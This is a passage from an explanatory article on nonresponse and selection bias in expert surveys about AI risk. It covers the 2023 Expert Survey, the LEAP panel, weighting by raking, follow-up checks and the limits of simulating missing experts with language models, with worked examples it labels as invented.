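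On a hypothetical list of 1,000 people, a concerned group making up 14% of the list puts the chance of some catastrophe at 20%, and everyone else puts it at 5%. The organiser gets 150 answers, 28% of them from the concerned group.

| | Invited | Answered | Didn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned people (20%) | 140 | 42 | 98 |
| Everyone else (5%) | 860 | 108 | 752 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
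| Average probability | 7.1% | 9.2% | 6.7% |

The first formula multiplies 0.85 by the gap of about 2.5 points between the last two averages, which gives 2.1 points. For the second, the propensities are 30% for the concerned group and about 12.6% for everyone else. The average of *p* × *y* is 1.38 points, and the product of the averages of *p* and *y* is 0.15 × 7.1, or 1.065. The covariance is the difference, 0.315, and dividing it by 0.15 also gives 2.1 points.

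The median doesn't move at all. It is 5% among the invitees and 5% among the respondents, and it would stay there until concerned people made up half of the answers, for which they would have to be about six times as likely to respond as the others. But the share of people who put the risk at 10% or more doubles, from 14% to 28%. A study can therefore report an accurate median and still greatly overstate how many experts are worried. (Real answers are more spread out than this, so a real median would usually move a little.)

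### Why the response rate is a poor guide

If twice as many people in each group had answered, the response rate would have been 30%, but concerned people would still have supplied 28% of the answers and the average would still have been 9.2%. Raising the response rate can even increase the error. If reminders bring in another 50 people, 30 of them concerned, the response rate rises from 15% to 20%, but the average moves further from the truth, to 10.4%.

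Studies of real surveys also find that the response rate is a poor predictor of bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes how the survey methodologists Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias and found very little correlation between its size and the nonresponse rate. In another case, researchers asked the same questions in two surveys, one with a response rate of 25% and a more thorough one with 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons, and the other seven differed by four to eight percentage points.

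How much refusals change the answers depends on why people take part. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, by Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), tests a theory in which a survey's topic causes bias when it affects people's decisions to take part. The theory predicts, among other things, that people cooperate more readily when the topic interests them. *The presentation of a web survey nonresponse and measurement error* cites the study as evidence for this prediction. It also cites Groves's later argument that bias arises when the influences on participation are related to what the survey measures.

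The National Research Council reports that people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates tend to find higher rates of volunteering. A survey about AI risk could have the same problem, because people who find the subject important have more reason to answer and are probably more worried about it. But a survey that covers several subjects can be badly biased on one and accurate on another, so no single figure describes the bias of the whole survey.

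### The argument over a 15% response rate

The 2023 Expert Survey made headlines with its median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, summarised the results in a forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter called lilly objected that the response rate was too low to support them. lilly thought that many AI researchers don't worry about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. lilly added that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

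AI Impacts answers that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Both sides are comparing the response rate with what is customary, which doesn't measure how much the refusals biased the answers.

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate the size of the problem. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. Christiano reasoned that if such people were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 20% (the exact figure is 18%). He thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation was about "progress in AI" and the largest demographic differences the survey team had found were about 1.5-fold.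 A 1.5-fold difference would put the true share at about 30%, or about 50% if concerned people were less likely to answer.

The same arithmetic shows that the median is less secure than it looks. If people who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (58% of the 2023 respondents) were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only half of the researchers invited. Any stronger effect would push the median among all those invited below 5%, perhaps to 2% or 3%, since people favour round numbers. Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team that found a median of 2% on a similar question. That team also wrote to NeurIPS and ICML authors and got answers from 20% of them, so the response rate alone can't explain the difference.

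Lilly's evidence was thin. It came from conversations with two computer science professors, and Grace asked why such an impression should be less biased than the survey. But a critic can point out that the survey's authors don't know what the researchers who didn't respond think, even if the critic doesn't know either. The authors have several indirect arguments that the bias is small.

### What the vague invitation can prevent

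The first argument is that people couldn't have based their decision to answer on their views on risk if they didn't know that the survey would ask about it. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving the topic out of a survey invitation. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* describes a 2022 experiment by McGregor and colleagues in which more people responded when they weren't told that the survey was about politics, which some people may find uninteresting. A vague invitation can probably attract some researchers who would have ignored a survey about extinction.

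People who know nothing about the questions still differ in how willing they are to answer. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, emailed NeurIPS and ICML authors about a study of how researchers see the future of AI. The email didn't mention AI safety, though it gave a question about AI's largest benefits and risks as an example. Gates recalls that the response rate was usually under 5%, and thinks the sample leaned towards friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money. It isn't obvious whether such people are more or less worried about AI than others.

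Some recipients could also work out what the Expert Survey was about. The invitation named some of the authors and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted a lot of publicity. AI Impacts points out that the linked pages didn't feature extinction prominently. In 2022 it also tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its concern about AI catastrophe. The logos made no systematic difference to response rates, although Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

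Even a careful comparison of response rates would have been incomplete, because a logo can change who answers without changing how many do. If the institute's name attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones, the response rate would stay the same but the average answer would rise. To detect this, the team would have to compare the opinions of people who had received different logos.

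### Did people leave when they saw the questions?

AI Impacts also argues that if sceptical researchers disliked questions about extinction, many would have left the survey when they reached them. In 2023, however, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished, and respondents skipped few of the questions they saw. AI Impacts calculates that even if the least concerned 5% had all left early and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.

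This is a good argument against the claim that respondents abandoned the 2023 survey in disgust. It is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished. The 2023 respondents were also paid, which gave those who had started a reason to continue even if they disliked the questions.

The 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing, 15% of those who opened it, are harder to dismiss. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including their answers would have reduced the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. That is a worst-case assumption. These people could see only three pages without answering anything, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many probably left for reasons unrelated to extinction.

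A much larger group, about 15,200 of the 18,459 people the team had working addresses for, never opened the questionnaire. They make up 97% of the nonrespondents, and how other people behaved after seeing the questions is only weak evidence about them.

### People who had thought little about AI risk

AI Impacts also addressed interest in the subject more directly, by looking at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Few of them can have taken part because they were worried about extinction, yet their median probability for it was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal.

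AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median by answering in large numbers. Even if all of the 10.3% of respondents who had given the subject "a great deal" of thought put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, 53% of the remaining respondents did too.

However, this argument compares two groups of respondents, and the people who didn't respond may not resemble either group. Two researchers might both have given the subject little thought, one because it seems remote but interesting and the other because it seems ridiculous. If the first is more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, the median for people who have thought little about it will be too high as well. Removing everyone with a strong interest also removes committed sceptics, some of whom have thought about these questions for decades.

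The argument holds better for the median than for other results. Since people who had thought more gave higher probabilities, having too many of them in the sample would still raise the mean and the share of worried respondents. It is hard to say by how much, because two tables in Sandkühler and colleagues seem to conflict. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which would put their median above 10%. In the other, the median on the same question is 5% for those who had "thought more". Either the tables define the group differently or one of them is wrong.

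### Comparing respondents with the people who stayed silent

The survey team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The largest difference was in employment. People from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate.

According to AI Impacts, women participated at about 66% of the rate for everyone invited. (In the journal article, the 66% is relative to nonrespondents, which would make it about 70% of the overall rate.) Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so a representative sample would have given slightly more moderate answers. The effect is small because only about one researcher in ten was a woman.

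The figure was 84% for people with undergraduate degrees from Asia. They expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than other respondents, and their median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. So their underrepresentation probably made the survey's results slightly less alarming. Equal response rates would have raised their share of the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence from about 39% to about 46%, which would have brought the average forecast forward by less than a year.

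These comparisons are reassuring about gender and place of education, but they can't rule out a bias in opinion, because public profiles don't show how worried people are about AI. In the volunteering surveys, volunteers answered more readily than non-volunteers within the same demographic groups. Worried and unworried researchers of the same sex, region and seniority could also differ in how readily they answer.

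### Who accepted LEAP's invitation

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel checked a characteristic much more closely related to opinion. Murphy and colleagues found that 14% of the people on their original invitation lists had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of those who answered the first survey. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the invitation lists but 8% of those who answered.

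The response rate of each group relative to everyone else follows from these shares. For people with ties to effective altruism it is

(28 ÷ 14) ÷ (72 ÷ 86) ≈ 2.4

For employees of top labs it is

(8 ÷ 18) ÷ (92 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.4

People with ties to effective altruism were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to join as people without them, and lab employees were about 40% as likely as everyone else. If 7% of all invitees had joined, about 14% of those with ties to effective altruism would have, compared with 6% of the others.

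The 2.4 may be too high, because the two percentages cover slightly different groups. The 14% excludes the 172 invitees whom others had recommended and the people whom the team added later, but some of them may be among the respondents. Suppose that 50 of the panel's 339 experts came through referral and that 60% of those 50 had ties to effective altruism. (Both assumptions are invented.) Without those 50, the share with ties would fall from 28% to about 22%, and the relative response rate from 2.4 to about 1.8. Staff of the research group Epoch AI, whom the team invited but left out of its comparison group, could have a similar effect.

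The definition of ties to effective altruism was also very broad. It included anyone whose employer had ever received money from the movement's funders or whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk, even if they didn't consider themselves part of the movement. It also included people who described themselves as effective altruists or as close to the movement. The team may have found these self-descriptions easier to discover for people who joined than for people who never replied.

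Even a ratio of 1.8 is larger than the differences Christiano thought likely in the Expert Survey. It is compatible with his view, though, because community membership is only weakly related to opinion. Suppose that 80% of people with ties to effective altruism are worried about AI catastrophe, compared with 30% of everyone else. With LEAP's shares, worried people would make up 37% of the invitees and 44% of the respondents. Although people with ties to the movement are 2.4 times as likely to respond as those without, worried people would be only about 1.3 times as likely to respond as those who aren't worried.

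An effect of 1.3 is slightly below the 1.4 that would bring the Expert Survey's true median to the edge of 5%. The effect in that survey may well be smaller, because a vague request for 15 minutes gives people less reason to choose according to their views than an invitation to join a monthly panel on AI. But LEAP's figures show that selection effects this large can occur among AI experts, so the concern raised by the survey's critics is plausible.

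LEAP's counts also show how participation varied by profession.

| Type of expert | People on the extended list | Completed at least one survey | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

These rates are approximate. The total of 280 is well below the panel's 339 experts, and people who came by referral may account for much of the difference. The team also reclassified people by their current employers, which brings the number of industry experts to 76. Even so, policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part as industry staff, so an unweighted average of LEAP's panelists would give think tanks much more weight than their share of the invitation list.

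LEAP did well at recruiting senior people. Half of its respondents had more than ten years of experience, compared with 56% of the invitees. The most cited computer scientists who took part averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 among those invited. Senior people therefore don't always avoid such studies, though they were scarcer among the Expert Survey's respondents.

### Why people decline

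How much a refusal changes the results depends on the reason for it. A researcher's absence is unlikely to bias the average if she ignores the invitation because her daughter is ill, but much more likely to if she thinks the whole subject is nonsense. Few people who decline explain why, so the study's organizers often have to infer their reasons from who is missing.

Some people say they lack the time. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who criticised the survey's choice of conferences, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to be heard. The low response rate among highly cited researchers fits her guess about junior people.

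Refusals for lack of time can still be related to opinion. AI Impacts acknowledges that someone who says she is too busy might have found 15 minutes if she had been more worried about AI.

The evidence that employer rules keep experts from joining is mostly indirect. Participation in LEAP is low among industry staff, especially top-lab employees, as we would expect if companies discouraged them from making public forecasts. But they may also be unusually busy or care little about the payment, and some of the contact details may have been out of date. The most direct evidence is that several LEAP members skip certain questions because they have inside information. Confidentiality therefore limits what some experts will answer after joining, but we can't tell from this how many didn't join because of it.

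If people at top labs refuse to take part, the direction of the resulting bias is unclear. They might expect faster progress than other experts because they have seen unreleased systems, or they might be less worried because they trust their colleagues to manage the risks.

Some people may decline because they distrust the organisers or their funders. *The presentation of a web survey* notes that people respond more readily to government agencies than to other sponsors. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, and Scientific American quotes critics who think this may have influenced the survey's questions. However, none of the researchers in the article gives the funding as a reason for refusing.

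The closest example of a stated reason of this kind comes from the 2024 round, when AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Of the tens of thousands invited, 12 used it. Among other motives, two of them said they wanted to prevent the likely consequences of such research, such as calls to slow down AI or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems.

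The best-documented opinion-related reason for refusing is that experts reject the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and that some asked respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

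The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused Müller and Bostrom's invitation to take part in their survey. He wrote that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire", and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom had anticipated such refusals, and their invitation to the most cited authors asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile.

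Some sceptics and people who dislike the questions did respond. Seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents said there would never be a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, completed the 2023 Expert Survey but later regretted it because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Nobody knows how many people with similar views did not take part.

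Müller and Bostrom chose 28 nonrespondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help to measure bias. Three answered, including two from the group of most cited authors. Both of those two expected human-level machines earlier than was typical of their group, whereas a critic would predict that nonrespondents expect them later. But three answers are far too few to settle anything, and the people who answered after a personal appeal may not resemble the 25 who still refused.

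AI Impacts' 12 explanations don't settle the matter either, but they allow a rough calculation. AI Impacts suggests that something like 10% of nonrespondents might decline because of their opinions, though it doubts the figure is that high. Suppose that 10% do, that all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and that the other nonrespondents think like the respondents. The share of invited researchers giving at least 5% would then be about 53% instead of 58%, and the median would still be 5%. If two in 12 nonrespondents declined because of their opinions, as in the poll itself, the share would fall to just under half.

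## Can payment, replacement invitees and weighting correct for refusals?

An organiser can deal with refusals by paying and reminding invitees, inviting replacements, and weighting the answers received. Only payment and reminders can bring in people who would otherwise not take part, since replacement and weighting rely on those already willing.

### What payment and reminders buy

The Expert Survey pays its respondents $50 each. AI Impacts puts the total at about $100,000 and describes sending the money to 2,000 people in many countries as miserable. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a year of monthly surveys. The 2026 economists study paid experts by the hour for five to ten hours.

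| Study | Payment | Typical time | Payment per hour | Share of invited experts who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey (2023) | $50 | 15 minutes | about $200 | 15% |
| LEAP | $167 per survey | 44 minutes | about $230 | about 7% |
| Economists study | $500 to $1,000 | 8 hours | $100 | 3% |

The study with the highest payment for a single survey had the lowest response rate, but it also required by far the most work, so we can't isolate the effect of payment from the table. To measure that effect, an organiser would have to randomly assign invitees to different payments for the same survey. AI Impacts has tried different payments over the years to raise its response rate, but its FAQ doesn't describe their effect.

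The evidence on reminders is somewhat better. When AI Impacts tested different invitations in 2022, 8% to 9% of recipients responded, compared with about 17% after several reminders. So with only one email, the team would have missed roughly half of the respondents.

Whether a payment also reduces bias depends on who responds because of it. In the earlier hypothetical list of 1,000 people, 140 concerned people put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the other 860 put it at 5%, so the true average is 7.1%. Suppose a payment doubles the response rate from 15% to 30%.

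| Effect of the payment | Concerned people who answer | Others who answer | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 42 | 108 | 9.2% |
| Doubles everyone's chance of answering | 84 | 216 | 9.2% |
| Adds 15 percentage points to everyone's chance | 63 | 237 | 8.2% |
| Persuades only unconcerned people | 42 | 258 | 7.1% |

Payment reduces the bias most if it works best on people who have no other reason to answer. That is plausible, because $50 may matter more to someone bored by AI risk than to someone fascinated by it. But $50 also means more to a PhD student than to an engineer at a top lab, so the same payment could make lab employees an even smaller share of respondents.

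Money can also attract people who rush through the questions. LEAP excludes anyone who averages under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per explanation. After three surveys, only two experts had met both conditions.

AI Impacts suggests paying some people far more than $50 in order to measure the remaining bias. Suppose a team offers $500 to 500 randomly chosen invitees. At the usual $50, 15% of people answer and their average estimate is 9.2%. At $500, 40% answer and their average is 8%. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $500, the additional people must average about 7.3%. The team would then know something about people who don't normally answer, although 60% of the invitees would still not have responded. The 200 answers would cost $100,000, as much as all the payments in an ordinary round.

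### Inviting someone else

Murphy and colleagues extended LEAP's initial sampling frame from about 1,770 people to about 4,000. The industry list grew the most, from 561 people to 1,640, and 57 of the 1,640 took part. At the same participation rate, the initial industry list would have supplied about 20 participants.

Most of the extra industry invitations went to more staff at the same companies. The team also invited 20 more researchers from each think tank with a response rate of 10% or less, and ten more from each with a rate above 10% and up to 20%. Since the team had started with five people per think tank, this generally meant 20 more if nobody had answered and ten more if one person had.

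Inviting replacements gets more organisations onto the panel, but it also replaces people who decline with people who are more willing. Suppose 20% of the staff at AI companies like making forecasts and accept an invitation 10% of the time, while the other 80% accept only 2% of the time. About 3.6% of invitees will accept, close to LEAP's rate for industry. People who like forecasting will make up 56% of those who accept, whether the organiser invites 561 people or 1,640. Sending more invitations makes the result more precise but leaves the panel just as unrepresentative.

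Replacing people who decline makes more sense for a small panel meant to provide the best judgment. If a study of AI and epidemics needs a virologist and the first one declines, a second virologist is much better than an empty place. Replacement becomes a problem when an organiser treats the second virologist's answers as evidence of what the first one thinks.

Murphy and colleagues sensibly took their weighting targets from the initial frame alone, though their results also include people from the extended lists and people whom other invitees recommended. Industry staff made up 32% of the initial frame and 41% of the extended one, mainly because the team added so many of them. If the targets had included everyone, the team's difficulty in recruiting one group would have changed the population the panel was supposed to represent.

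### Raking, step by step

Weighting keeps the same respondents but changes how much each one counts. The calculation is easy with a single characteristic. For example, if a group makes up 18% of the target population and 8% of respondents, each member gets a weight of 18 ÷ 8, or 2.25.

LEAP's categories for age, experience, gender, education and so on produce 6,144 combinations, too many to weight separately with a panel of 339 experts. Raking instead uses only the totals for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights to match one characteristic's totals, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the weights match them all.

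In this example, 8 of 100 respondents work at top AI labs and 28 have ties to effective altruism. The targets are 18% and 14%. All four figures come from LEAP, but the overlap between the two groups is invented.

| | Lab, ties | Lab, no ties | Elsewhere, ties | Elsewhere, no ties | All lab staff | All with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2 | 6 | 26 | 66 | 8 | 28 |
| After matching the lab target | 4.5 | 13.5 | 23.2 | 58.8 | 18 | 27.7 |
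| After matching the ties target | 2.3 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 69.9 | 18.3 | 14 |
| After another round | 2.2 | 15.8 | 11.8 | 70.2 | 18 | 14 |

The first adjustment multiplies the weights of lab staff by 18 ÷ 8 and everyone else's by 82 ÷ 92. The share of people with ties is still about twice its target, so the second adjustment multiplies their weights by 14 ÷ 27.7 and the others' by 86 ÷ 72.3. That raises the lab share slightly above 18%, and one more round brings both shares to their targets.

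Each lab employee without ties now counts as 2.6 people, and each person with ties who works elsewhere counts as 0.45. If people with ties put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% on average and everyone else at 5%, weighting lowers the overall average from 9.2% to 7.1%.

Weighting gives a few people a large influence, so the 100 weighted answers are only about as precise as 81 equally weighted ones. Raking also bases the overlap between characteristics on the respondents. Even if 6% of the people invited were lab employees with ties to effective altruism, the procedure would give that group 2.2% of the total weight, because neither target covers the combination.

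### How far weighting moved the forecasts

LEAP weights its experts by years of experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top lab. It also gives each of its four professional groups a quarter of the total weight. Policy researchers made up 34% of respondents, so this reduces their share to 25%. The equal shares reflect a choice about whose views should count. They don't correct for refusals, because the groups weren't equally large on the invitation list.

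The weighted respondents to the first survey match most of the targets fairly well.

| Characteristic | Target | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Have a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
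| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Weighting moved the share of panelists with a postgraduate degree away from its target and lowered the share with ties to effective altruism slightly too far. Raking that runs until every total fits would leave no such gaps in the characteristics it uses. Missing information about some panelists or a limit on the largest weights could explain the gaps.

The weights barely changed the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians for every forecast and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the experts' answers. In each of the first three surveys, the typical shift was zero and at least half of the shifts lay between −0.09 and 0.01 standard deviations. The largest shift was −0.38. If the answers to a question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of −0.09 would lower the median by less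 than two points, and a shift of −0.38 would lower it by nearly eight.

These surveys asked about topics such as mathematics benchmarks, electricity use and driverless taxis. People with ties to effective altruism probably differ more from other experts about catastrophes than about taxis, so weighting could matter more for LEAP's later questions on catastrophic risk. It could also matter more for averages than for medians, which shift less easily.

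Weighting had a larger effect in the 2026 economists study. Only 26% of its economists had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of its sampling frame, and 35% were in North America, compared with 55% of the frame. The team raked on only those two characteristics because the sample was small. The economist with the largest weight counted about 13 times as much as the one with the smallest.

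Weighting left the median forecast for annual US economic growth at 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050. In the scenario where AI progresses rapidly, it lowered the 2050 growth forecast from 4.0% to 3.5%. In the same scenario, it also lowered the 2050 forecast for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, from 58% to 55%. Participation was 62.6% in 2025, so weighting made this forecast more dramatic, increasing the predicted decline by about two-thirds.

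So weighting can make forecasts either more or less extreme, even within one study. An organiser can't tell in advance which it will do, and has to calculate the effect for each question.

### When a few people stand in for many

All of these corrections assume that the people who answered resemble those in the same group who didn't. In LEAP, for example, the lab employees who joined have to represent those who ignored the email.

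When this assumption fails, weighting can remove only part of the bias. Suppose again that 14% of invitees have ties to effective altruism, and that 80% of them are worried about AI catastrophe, compared with 30% of everyone else. Worried people put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the others put it at 5%, so the true average is 10.6%. Suppose also that 28% of respondents have ties to the movement and that, within each group, worried people are twice as likely to answer as the others. The unweighted average is then 13.7%, and weighting by ties to effective altruism lowers it only to 12.8%.

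The weighted result was still more than two points too high, but an organiser who saw that small change might conclude that refusals had done little harm. A small shift after weighting shows that the chosen characteristics make little difference to the answer, but it doesn't rule out the influence of other factors. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their characteristics may not capture all the variation in opinion.

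LEAP's lab employees are a hard test of the assumption. The initial frame contained about 320 of them, and they made up 8% of respondents to the first survey. If that share held for all 339 experts on the panel, about 27 people would represent the 320. Weighting roughly doubles the influence of the lab employees on the panel.

Those 27 lab employees could easily be unusual. They had time for a monthly survey, and their employers either didn't object or weren't asked. Suppose they put the chance of some catastrophe at 20%, while lab employees as a whole put it at 5% and everyone outside the labs puts it at 10%. The true average is then 9.1%. Without weighting, the panel's average would be 10.8%, and raising the labs' share to 18% would move it further from the truth, to 11.8%. If the 27 were typical of their colleagues and also said 5%, the same weighting would correct the average from 9.6%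 to 9.1%. LEAP's data on age, employer and education can't show which of these cases is closer to reality.

Famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, made up 11% of the economists study's sampling frame, but only two were among its 69 economists. The study weighted on other characteristics but not on fame. If it had, the weighting would have been even more lopsided, with those two people supplying 11% of the result.

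### Checks that don't rely on resemblance

The most direct way to find out what people who didn't take part think is to pick some of them at random, contact them again personally, and ask only one or two questions, perhaps for a larger payment. Müller and Bostrom tried this with 28 people and got three answers, so it takes more effort than one further email.

A successful follow-up of even a small sample of nonrespondents would strongly influence a survey's estimate. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose the organisers had followed up 200 nonrespondents, 100 had answered, and 45% of those had given at least 5%. Nonrespondents made up 85% of the people contacted, so the combined estimate would be 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 45%, or about 47%. The 100 new people would influence this estimate more than the 2,778 original respondents.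 They would also account for most of its margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The calculation assumes that the 100 who refused again hold similar views to the 100 who answered.

Comparing early and late respondents is easier, because the organiser already has the data. The comparison assumes that people who answer only after several reminders are more like those who never answer. The 2022 Expert Survey probably had plenty of both early and late respondents, given how much reminders raised its response rate. If the late respondents were less worried than the early ones, non-respondents might be less worried still. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that non-respondents share their views, because late respondents may simply have been busy, while people who think the whole subject is nonsense will ignore every reminder.

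An organiser can also calculate the range of results that nonrespondents could produce. If every nonrespondent to the 2023 survey would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share of people giving it at least 5% would be 9%. If all of them would have given it at least 5%, the share would be 94%. The true figure must lie between these two, provided the respondents' answers are accurate. This method puts no useful limit on the median, because more than half of the people contacted did not respond and their answers could put it almost anywhere.

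AI Impacts' worst-case calculation for people who left the survey partway gave a much narrower range because so few people left. For people who never started, the range is useful only with a further assumption. If the share among nonrespondents is within 20 percentage points of the share among respondents, the true share is between 41% and 75%. It is a majority only if the share among nonrespondents is no more than about nine points lower. Critics and defenders of the survey can then debate whether a nine-point gap is likely, which is a more precise question than whether a 15% response rate is good enough.

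### Can a language model replace a missing expert?

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose avoiding recruitment altogether by replacing the human panelists with language models. They give one model five roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst. The simulated panelists go through the rounds of a Delphi study, and another instance of the model summarises their answers. Three rounds with human experts typically take three to four months, whereas an organiser can rerun the simulation whenever the evidence changes.

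Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with three studies of human experts. In one study, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8 points. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. This is a good result for the simulations, and newer models may do better. However, the first panel's estimates were higher than the second's, and Claude's were higher still, so Claude must have been even further from the second panel.

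The results were less consistent elsewhere. In the ransomware study with nine cybersecurity experts, the models came close to the human medians for most probabilities, but not for quantities such as the number of attackers. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120. The gaps tended to be largest for distant dates and open-ended quantities, which is a drawback because AI risk elicitations often concern catastrophes decades away.

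The simulated panelists were also much less independent than five people would be. In the ransomware study, the same model's answers in different roles initially differed by 2.4 points on average, while different models' answers in the same role differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw the summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Adding a simulated lab engineer to the panel might therefore change the result less than switching to another company's model.

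For an organiser who wants a number for a risk model, this may be acceptable. Organisers can also use the simulation to help test questions before busy experts see them. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated panelists misread a question about ransom size, and their written reasoning showed that the question's wording was ambiguous. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

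A model simulating a lab employee may not reproduce the views of the employees missing from the panel. It can draw on what such people have written publicly and on any evidence the organiser supplies, but not on what they know about unreleased systems or would say only anonymously. The organiser also has no answers from the missing employees to check the simulation against.

Existing tests give little reason to trust simulated experts as a correction for refusals. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six cybersecurity professionals and asked six language models to simulate people with the same backgrounds. The simulated experts' answers varied too little and stayed closer to the middle of the scale than the real experts' answers. The researchers concluded that simulated experts are useful for trying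 out a survey and suggesting hypotheses but shouldn't replace real ones. That seems reasonable, although the sample was very small and several of the models were old.

Simulations of the general public have a related flaw. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and simulated members of the same party disagreed too little. A simulated effective altruist or lab employee might be a similar caricature. That would be a serious problem, because weighting already deals with differences between groups. The organiser still needs to know how the members of a group who didn't answer differ from those who did.

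*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* proposes a method that makes simulated opinions more realistic, partly by adjusting them to match the overall answers of the population and of each party. Nobody has such answers for experts who decline a survey on AI risk.

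## What should a study record about whom it invited?

Most ways of checking or correcting a panel rely on information the team has to collect while recruiting, because details such as who received a forwarded email are much harder to find out a year later. LEAP's organisers could correct for ties to effective altruism only because they had looked for such ties among both the people they invited and those who joined.

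A study should record whom the panel is meant to represent, which lists the names came from, and how the team chose whom to invite from those lists. Each list needs a date, because people change jobs. An engineer may leave an AI company between the day the team copies her name and the day she answers, so the team has to decide in advance which date determines her group.

For each recruitment channel, the study should also record how many people the team found, how many it contacted, and how many of those refused, did not reply, failed the eligibility check or took part. It should include the full text of the invitation, because one that mentions extinction may attract different people from one that mentions progress. It should also state what participants were paid, who funded the study, and how many invitees already knew the organisers.

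### Six response rates from one set of answers

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes the standard rules for counting survey outcomes. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) sorts everyone in a sample into four categories: people who answered, eligible people who didn't, people whose eligibility is unknown, and ineligible people.

Suppose a team recruits through an author list, referrals and a public form, and checks eligibility with screening questions at the start of the survey. All the emails arrive, and everyone who refuses is known to be eligible. (The numbers are invented.)

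| | Author list | Referrals | Public form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 800 | 200 | Unknown |
| Complete answers | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Partial answers | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Refused | 40 | 10 | Unknown |
| Ineligible | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Silent | 600 | 100 | Unknown |

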